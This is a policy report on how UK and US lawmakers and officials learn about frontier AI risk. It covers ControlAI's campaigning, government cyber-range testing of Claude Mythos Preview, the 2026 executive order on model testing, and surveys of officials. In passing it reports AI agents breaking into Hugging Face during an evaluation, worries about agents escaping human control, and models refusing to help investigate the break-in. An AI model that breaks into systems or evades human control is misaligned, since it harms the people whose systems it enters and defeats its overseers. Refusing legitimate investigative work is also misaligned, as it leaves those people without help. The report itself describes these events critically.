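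Making the case in public is better evidence of a lawmaker's conviction. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath argues at length for an international pause. He mentions ControlAI, but he also cites the head of MI5, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's chief executive, so his view is hard to attribute to any one briefing.

### ControlAI against other campaigns

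lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI supplied data and had the chance to comment on the draft. They disclose all of this, but their assessment is not independent.

They found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 supporters a year, with roughly three staff working on Parliament. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient of the campaigns they compared, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Among the other campaigns, the People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Zero Hour, a small group promoting a climate and nature bill, has averaged about 45 MPs and peers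 a year.

ControlAI does less well when only MPs are counted. Its 125 supporters include 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour's and less than half that of the People's Pledge. The claim about efficiency also depends on how many staff Zero Hour had. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each member of its parliamentary staff. The assessment's table lists one or two people doing this work at Zero Hour, which puts its figure between 22 and 45.

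However, ControlAI's subject was harder to campaign on. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour launched, whereas few lawmakers had ever discussed superintelligence. ControlAI also began without contacts in Parliament, celebrity backers or an existing public movement. It still recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour, which is impressive even if it isn't the record that the assessment suggests.

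lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that signatures aren't policy. ControlAI also claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Its clearest contribution is in drafting. It helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel write an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It also drafted the bill to prohibit superintelligence that Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This is the kind of help to a willing legislator that Hall and Deardorff call a subsidy, and it is much easier to document than a change of mind.

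More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. The government said a ban wasn't the right approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The letter is stronger evidence of support for a ban than the earlier statement, which didn't mention one. But it came within two months of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that news could have alarmed lawmakers who had never met a campaigner.

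Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point". He cited the UK AI Security Institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, so it may have had some influence there, but the institute, a government body, was telling him much the same thing.

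lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI must have been a major cause of lawmakers speaking out, because so many have done so only in Britain. The comparison between countries counts for something. Britain also differs in other ways, though, having hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and built up a large government testing body.

### Campaigners and Hinton in Congress

In the United States, ControlAI has mostly briefed congressional staff. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices.

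The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced AI, also met mostly with congressional staff. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported in 2025 that the group had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. It tried to meet most of the staff who handled AI policy for half an hour about once a quarter. He was startled by how many of them "had simply never heard" that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the argument explained calmly and simply.

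He didn't say how many staff that was, and he was writing an appeal for donations to keep the group open, so he had reason to stress how badly Congress needed it. He gave examples in a later post in the same series, which García Martínez quotes. In early 2025 he met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't readily interpret how a large language model works, and an office director who wanted materials explaining what a data centre is. These examples also come from him, so they don't corroborate his claim. Congress has since seen Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face, so such gaps are probably less common now.

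Green-Lowe acknowledges that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, because refusing would cause more offence. He says three offices accepted his group's edits to their bills, which is better evidence than the number of meetings. But none of the bills passed, and outsiders can't check his claim because, he says, Washington etiquette prevents him from naming the offices.

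Geoffrey Hinton has an easier time getting lawmakers' attention. He won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and his research on neural networks underlies modern AI. On 16 September 2026 he privately briefed members of Congress at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other announced speakers as Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

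Nobody took minutes or testified under oath at the briefing, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, so the public knows about it only from what participants told reporters. Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) says he made this remark during the briefing, but HuffPost Greece says he made it to reporters afterwards, so it is unclear whether the lawmakers heard the deadline from him.

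Hinton's deadline of about a year was an estimate of how long Congress has to act, not of when superintelligence will arrive. He said that researchers used to expect it in 30 to 50 years, that many now expect it within a few years, and that AI has begun designing better AI. If those researchers are right, and a major law takes years to pass and enforce, the deadline is reasonable. But it depends on forecasts that no lawmaker could check during a briefing.

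Sanders invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and the only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Sanders had described the subject in advance as the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. That description may have put off senators who doubted that there were any. Kennedy did not seem to be a sceptic, since at around the same time he was trying to fast-track his own bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control.

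Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that these were the last few minutes to gain meaningful control over AI agents. Kennedy argued that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species, as Hinton forecast, would be worth taking seriously, but he thought Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution.

### Extinction and present harms

Sceptics worry that speculative risks will draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as sexual deepfakes. Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the technology think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made a related argument in a statement to a Senate forum on AI, warning that "dogmatic narratives should not drown out pragmatic discussions". She objected especially to the phrase "God-like AI", which she thought was designed to polarise people.

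Omaar compared the fear of superintelligence to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider is a useful example of a false alarm, which the California report's history of tobacco and fossil fuels lacks. But CERN publicly answers fears about its collider, while the heads of leading AI companies have signed a warning about the technology they are building.

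She didn't want policymakers to ignore the risk. Since experts disagree and officials can't tell who is right, she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to alert if somebody built it. She did not list the present harms that officials were neglecting, so her statement supports the general worry about crowding out more than any particular claim about which harms are neglected.

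The worry is plausible because lawmakers have little time. An MP with three staff who gives ControlAI 45 minutes may not have another 45 for someone concerned about deepfakes. But lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. If ministers are neglecting present harms, meetings with campaigners against superintelligence are unlikely to be the main reason.

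Campaigners reply that they don't oppose AI in general. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says a ban would leave companies free to develop AI for defence, science and business. This addresses the fear of losing useful technology, but not the competition for lawmakers' attention. Kennedy's remark suggests a more direct reply, that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves some of a lawmaker's time. A sceptic could fairly ask how anyone knows the chance is as high as 1%.

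Interest in present harms may also lead to interest in future ones. García Martínez writes that sexual deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt whether existing law was adequate and seek a deeper understanding of AI. The Center for AI Policy held panels on subjects such as AI in music and education partly to meet staff it could later talk to about catastrophe. A researcher could check whether concern about future harms crowds out attention to present ones by using Hansard, the official record of Parliament, to count how often ControlAI's supporters raised deepfakes or lost jobs before and after they signed.

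## Government testing and access to unreleased models

Officials who don't want to rely on what companies or campaigners say a model can do can have government scientists test it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had been running the same kinds of hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. In the United States, the main testing unit is CAISI, according to Gizmodo.

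### How a test works

A government test starts with an agreement that gives the testers access to the model. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already had agreements to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company chooses whether to give each demonstration, so it can leave out a model that would embarrass it. A standing agreement makes that harder, but companies can decline to sign one.

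The testers then need to record which version of the model they have, because developers often keep working on a model after naming it. Engineers call each saved copy a checkpoint. Visitors to a demonstration usually learn only the model's name, which doesn't identify the checkpoint. The AI Security Institute warned in May that "later iterations of the same model" can change its estimates of what frontier AI can do.

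The next choice is whether to leave the safeguards on. A test with them on shows roughly what a customer could get the model to do, while a test with them off shows what someone could do after jailbreaking or stealing it. Officials need both results, because the difference shows how much depends on the safeguards working. In a demonstration, the presenter makes this choice, and the visitors may not think to ask about it.

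UK AISI "explicitly directed" Mythos to attack and gave it network access, as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The results therefore show how well Mythos can attack when told to, but not whether it would attack unprompted.

In a government test, the testers also set the task, whereas a company can pick one because its model happens to do it well. UK AISI uses two main kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges. The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack takes many steps, each depending on the ones before. UK AISI runs older models such as GPT-4o on the same range, so readers can see how much of a result is new.

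The testers run each task several times and count both successes and failures. They also limit the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that the model can use in each attempt. In April, UK AISI allowed Mythos up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder reports that older models stopped making progress early on the range, while the newest ones were still improving steeply after a million tokens. A demonstration short enough for a committee to watch in an afternoon may therefore be too short to show what the newest models can do.

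Finally, the testers report to officials, and someone decides what to make public. UK AISI published how many of Mythos's attempts succeeded. CAISI also shares some information about models with the public, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

The public sometimes learns only the conclusion of a government assessment. In late 2026, Trump administration officials and AI companies repeated "the government's assessment" that the companies' recent discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Around the same time, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's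 *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Both statements can be true, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start before the danger arrives, but outsiders cannot tell from a one-line assessment what the assessors examined.

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that ends with the attacker in full control. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's April results, and AISI tested a newer version of the model in May. It also used a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

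| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | Plausible true success rate | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not completed |

An official who watched one attempt in April would probably have seen Mythos fail, because seven of the ten attempts did. In May she would probably have seen the newer version succeed. Even if nobody had rehearsed or selected what she saw, she might have wrongly concluded from a failure that the model couldn't take over a network, or from a success that it could do so every time.

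Ten attempts give her a much better estimate, but it is still rough. If the April version's true success rate were 7%, it would finish three or more of ten attempts about one time in 40. If the true rate were 65%, it would finish three or fewer about as rarely. Statisticians conventionally treat all rates between those limits as compatible with the result, and the ranges in the table are calculated this way. The calculation is based on the assumption that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

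The improvement from 3 to 6 successes could also be due to chance. If both versions actually succeeded 45% of the time, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version is probably better, since it also completed a range that the earlier one couldn't, but ten attempts per version are too few for an official to tell a minister that Mythos's success rate doubled in a month.

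More attempts would settle the question, and about 42 with each version would be enough to detect a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60% four times out of five. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $30 per million it writes (R&D World, 2026), so an attempt using all 100 million tokens would cost between $500 and $3,000, and 42 attempts with one version would cost at most $126,000. Mythos may cost more, and testers' time would add to the total, but a government setting national policy on these models could afford it.

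The remaining uncertainty matters little to someone defending a network. Even if the newer version's true success rate is 26%, the bottom of its range, an attacker who can make five attempts unnoticed has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is probably the most useful of these results for policy. A rival's model did as well as the version of Mythos that Anthropic had announced and held back, which someone who saw only a demonstration of Mythos couldn't have known. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, reports that sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt that withholding Mythos alone kept the public safe. It's weaker evidence that such models are harmless, because OpenAI restricted its specialised version,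 GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved partners, and a successful attacker may have good reason to stay quiet.

The ranges also made the attacker's job easier, because UK AISI started the model inside undefended networks. The results therefore don't show whether Mythos could have got in from outside, or kept going while a security team tried to stop it. Companies that used Mythos on their own products provide a different kind of evidence, because they found real flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Finding flaws is only part of an attack, but the ranges don't measure that part well.

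### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos and other new models had alarmed officials. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for early access.

The government uses the classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA makes that decision in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and others. Although CAISI has the agreements with the companies, the order doesn't name it and gives its parent institute only a consulting role. Gizmodo wrote in June that a separate White House directive had "defanged" CAISI.

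Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

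Several of these terms limit what officials can learn. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The 30-day review period is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still meet the terms. R&D World reports that the maximum is down from 90 days, and cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review could easily have run past the release of the next model, which helps explain why companies would resist one. A 30-day review fits within the median gap, but it leaves testers little time to try a second approach if their first attempts at elicitation fail.

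The Congressional Research Service raised further problems in July. The scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems gives spies a target. Trump also provided no new money for the scheme.

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration showed that it could still stop a company from offering a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), which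 five Democratic senators signed, reports that the department let some trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials first cited an undisclosed security concern, which they later described as a narrow finding about jailbreaking.

If testers find something alarming during the 30 days, the order gives them no power to block the release, but another part of the government may have that power. This might persuade some companies considering the voluntary scheme to cooperate so as to avoid a surprise, and others to keep officials away from anything that could look alarming.

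### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework for early access on time but wouldn't say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, and three people familiar with the discussions said there were no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

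The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the framework's details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). The order told officials to design the framework with AI developers, so consulting them was expected. A White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners than those three. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Small developers that can't read the rules will find it harder to plan for them than the large companies that reviewed the draft.

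There is a fair case for keeping the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the framework is supposed to cover procedure, such as how a company submits a model, which officials handle it and what they must not disclose. Publishing that would reveal much less. The White House declined to explain its decision to Axios.

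The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were asking administration officials about the industry's influence on the framework. The White House does not seem to have published it as of early December.

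Five lawmakers signed the August letter to the administration: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. They asked what standard officials use to decide that a model is a security risk, which agencies decide, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They also asked how a company can challenge a decision, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

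They argued on constitutional grounds that Congress had delegated the export powers the administration used against Anthropic, so the administration had to keep Congress informed about how it used them. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but share prices move for many reasons. Their stronger example was that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models, because American models refused to help.

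### Who could use Mythos

About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, were using Mythos Preview while parts of the US government were still trying to get access. The table shows what is known about who had access in the spring of 2026.

| Body | Access to Mythos Preview | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested two versions, the first with early access | Well, by its own results |
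| NSA | Reportedly had access | Thinly |
| CAISI | Received a briefing before release, and had an agreement covering major new models | Fairly well, though it is unclear what it tested |
| CISA | Received a briefing before release, but reportedly lacked full access in May | By unnamed sources |
| Civilian departments | The White House was negotiating access in April | By unnamed sources |
| Congress | Briefings and a live demonstration | Well, by several accounts |
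| EU institutions | Unclear | Hardly at all |

The NSA reportedly has access to Mythos even though it belongs to the Department of War, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The evidence is indirect. The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, briefed two senators on Mythos, but he could have relied on other people's results. An administration official claimed that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, but the official could have meant the company's older products.

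Civilian departments had a practical reason to want Mythos. The Energy Department helps protect the electric grid and the Treasury helps protect the financial system, and the model could help them find weak points before an attacker did. Officials disagreed about Anthropic's motives. One told Axios that the company was using "fear tactics" and "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and admitted that it was working. The same official thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model. These views are compatible, because officials who suspect a company of exaggerating have more reason to test its model themselves.

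Trump's June order gave CISA part of the job of widening access. Within 30 days, the agency had to issue guidance to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the NSA and the other agencies had 60 days to decide which models were covered, so CISA's guidance could come due before the category was defined. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order told the national security agencies to work with companies on making the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, so those agencies were likely to stay ahead in access.

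Britain was unusually well placed for a foreign government because it had both early access and a body able to use it. Its publications also helped people elsewhere. Members of Congress who watched Mythos at the demonstration on 13 May could already have read on a British government website that the model had completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Much less is known about other governments. Sources told Axios in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the American framework. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. Allies can evidently lose access to American models suddenly, under rules they may not be allowed to read. The June suspension of Mythos 5 applied to foreign nationals, which on its face includes UK AISI staff, and it isn't publicly known whether the Commerce Department made an exception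 for them.

### What Congress has instead of a testing body

Congress has no body of its own that tests frontier models. It once had the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study technical subjects for its committees and stopped funding in 1995. The office wrote reports, and would have needed more staff, more computers and an agreement with Anthropic to test Mythos. But it could have told members what to ask at the demonstration and explained UK AISI's results to them afterwards.

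Two other bodies do some of this work. The Congressional Research Service can explain a policy quickly, as it did with the June order five weeks after Trump signed it. It identified most of the order's gaps from the text but couldn't fill them, because the missing details lay with the administration. The Government Accountability Office can also run tests, and its investigators covertly got attack plans from four leading chatbots. That approach works for products on sale but not for models that a company has shown only to chosen partners. Congress depends most on what others tell it about those models.

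Members of Congress may get more information now that Democrats have won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. The five senators who wrote in August were in the minority and could only request information. Their party will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many there will be.

It is less clear whether Congress will create a permanent committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a select panel, while some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. A committee could demand the framework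 or a company's test records, but to test a model it would still need someone with the skills and access.

### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Testing a model shortly before release can miss dangers that arise earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. A review in the last 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners could easily have come too late to prevent the break-in.

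Embedded evaluators are meant to deal with this problem. They would work inside a company for long periods and could watch how it develops and uses its models. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also wanted companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government to be able to block unsafe models. He said Anthropic had already taken many of these steps, but a company can reverse steps it takes voluntarily.

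Three proposals in Congress would make outside testing compulsory. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let the commerce secretary block a release. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

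A company would find it harder to choose or dismiss government evaluators than a firm it hires. Government evaluators could still grow sympathetic to the company staff they see every day, and the government would have to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more. Independent organisations might recruit more easily, but if the companies choose and pay them, they have a reason not to be too harsh. Either kind of evaluator would see much more than a visitor to a demonstration, including the attempts that failed.

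Any of these arrangements would be slow to take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company releasing one frontier model every 49 days would put out about 11 in that time.

The White House has a nearer deadline for external auditors, 31 December 2026, which follows from the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor that checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that reads the audits and enforces fixes. The law firm notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

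Hashim and colleagues write that the administration's AI task force set the December deadline, while Reuters quotes the White House as saying the companies agreed to it. In early December, it was too soon to know whether all six companies would meet the deadline.

The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after they are due to hire the auditors, so an auditor that starts on time may at first have no agreed standards to audit against. The auditor could sensibly use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be judging rules it had helped to make.

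The auditors' job is also narrower than UK AISI's. They are to check whether a company's controls and detection systems work, and they could do that without measuring how often the model can take over a network. Under the accord, their reports go to the company's own board, so an official who wants to read one may have to ask the company.

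## What officials say they believe

A test result can influence policy only if officials hear about it and believe it. Researchers have studied officials' beliefs about AI through confidential surveys and collections of public statements. Nearly all of this research is American. The surveys mostly reached people outside Congress, while the statements come from its members, so researchers can't yet compare what the same officials believe with what they say.

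### Forecasts from national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of that group, 47% had served in the defence department and 36% in the State Department. Only 17%, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress.

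The survey defined an AGI-like system as a future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. A superintelligent one would significantly surpass humans in all of them. Its AGI definition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter because it covers every domain, not just most paid work, but looser because it doesn't require the system to work without supervision.

Each respondent named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% (their best guess) and 90% chance of AGI arriving. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents guessed 2035 or earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's online summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, adds that the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. The median best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never happen.

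Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year before their best guess. The researchers kept their best guesses and dropped their other years. That was sensible, but if 15% of the sample had trouble with the question, the 2040 figure deserves less weight than the 2032 one.

Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million or more people by 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Most put the chance of extinction over the next 50 years below 1%.

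They were far more worried about losing control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology misreports this in its summary as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. The share who thought it more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half, since a quarter of the answers were 75% or higher and half were 33% or lower.

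It is also unclear what respondents took "outside human control" to mean. Someone who put its probability at 33%, and the probability of a catastrophe below 5%, must think that about 85% or more of such cases would cause fewer than 10 million deaths. That makes sense if the person was imagining an AI agent that operates on the internet without human control for a week. It is less plausible if they were imagining a permanent loss of control, which is what the summary describes.

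IST also highlights its finding that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave a figure for both, so the 61% is about 34 people, less than a third of the sample, although the foreword attributes the view to "a majority of respondents". About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as 1% to 5%, so their risk estimates could be above or below their own limits.

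### Who answered

IST invited 350 people to take the survey, finding them through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions.

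The recruitment is a bigger problem than the sponsor. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important issue. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias, despite the foreword's claim that the sample size kept the audience from being "overly biased in either direction". About 44 respondents saw at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The share among everyone invited would be 13% if none of the 239 people who didn't complete the survey agreed, and 81% if all of them did. The true share is surely nearer the middle of that range, but the survey data aren't enough to estimate it.

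The survey also asked what the national security community most fails to understand about AI. Several respondents said the government lacks technical staff and can't test systems itself, so it has to take companies at their word. One wrote that the knowledge gap can make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". Another thought the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. The respondents know the agencies well, and their answers support the concern about officials learning from developers. However, because respondents were asked to name a gap, their answers can't show how many would have brought one up unprompted.

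Answers may also have changed while the survey was open. It began before Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the House committee and was still running when the company released Mythos 5 in June. Several people said their forecasts had grown shorter in recent months. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agent had reached Hugging Face's servers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss that incident alongside their results, but respondents expressed their fears about control before the disclosure. A repeat of the survey would probably find more alarm.

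### Before and after ChatGPT

Local officials have little connection to the closed briefings on Mythos, but researchers have sampled their views more carefully. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two waves of a survey of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local officials, drew random samples and obtained 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the survey.

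| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points. With samples of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about six points. Party mix doesn't explain the rise either, because the 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans, which by itself would have lowered support by about a point.

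Opinion among local officials almost certainly shifted, but ChatGPT may not have been the cause. Companies also released GPT-4, Google's Bard and several image generators that year, and Sam Altman testified to the Senate the month the 2023 survey began. Support may also have been rising before November 2022, and two surveys aren't enough to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

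Each survey also questioned different people, so the results can't show whether any individual changed their mind. A stronger study would have followed the same officials and compared those who tried ChatGPT with those who didn't, although officials already interested in AI would have been more likely to try it. Asking about regulation of an unrelated industry would also have helped to check whether officials had become keener on regulation in general.

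It is less clear whether officials' expectations of AI changed. In their main analysis, which counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in expectations about particular effects, such as those on jobs, surveillance or war. When they instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them, they found that officials in 2023 expected significantly fewer benefits than before. Officials' answers about the period up to 2100 were also much gloomier. Together, these results suggest that officials became more pessimistic and that the main analysis understated the change.

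Just over half of the officials said they didn't feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and about 30% said they did. Many must therefore have wanted regulation without feeling that they understood the technology. That is reasonable, since most people who want nuclear power regulated don't know how to run a reactor either, but it makes support for regulation a poor measure of how much officials have learned. If ChatGPT caused the shift, officials changed their views because of a product anyone could try, without a private demonstration.

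### Officials who consult AI

Many federal officials now use AI in their work. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI level with traditional sources such as experts and web searches.

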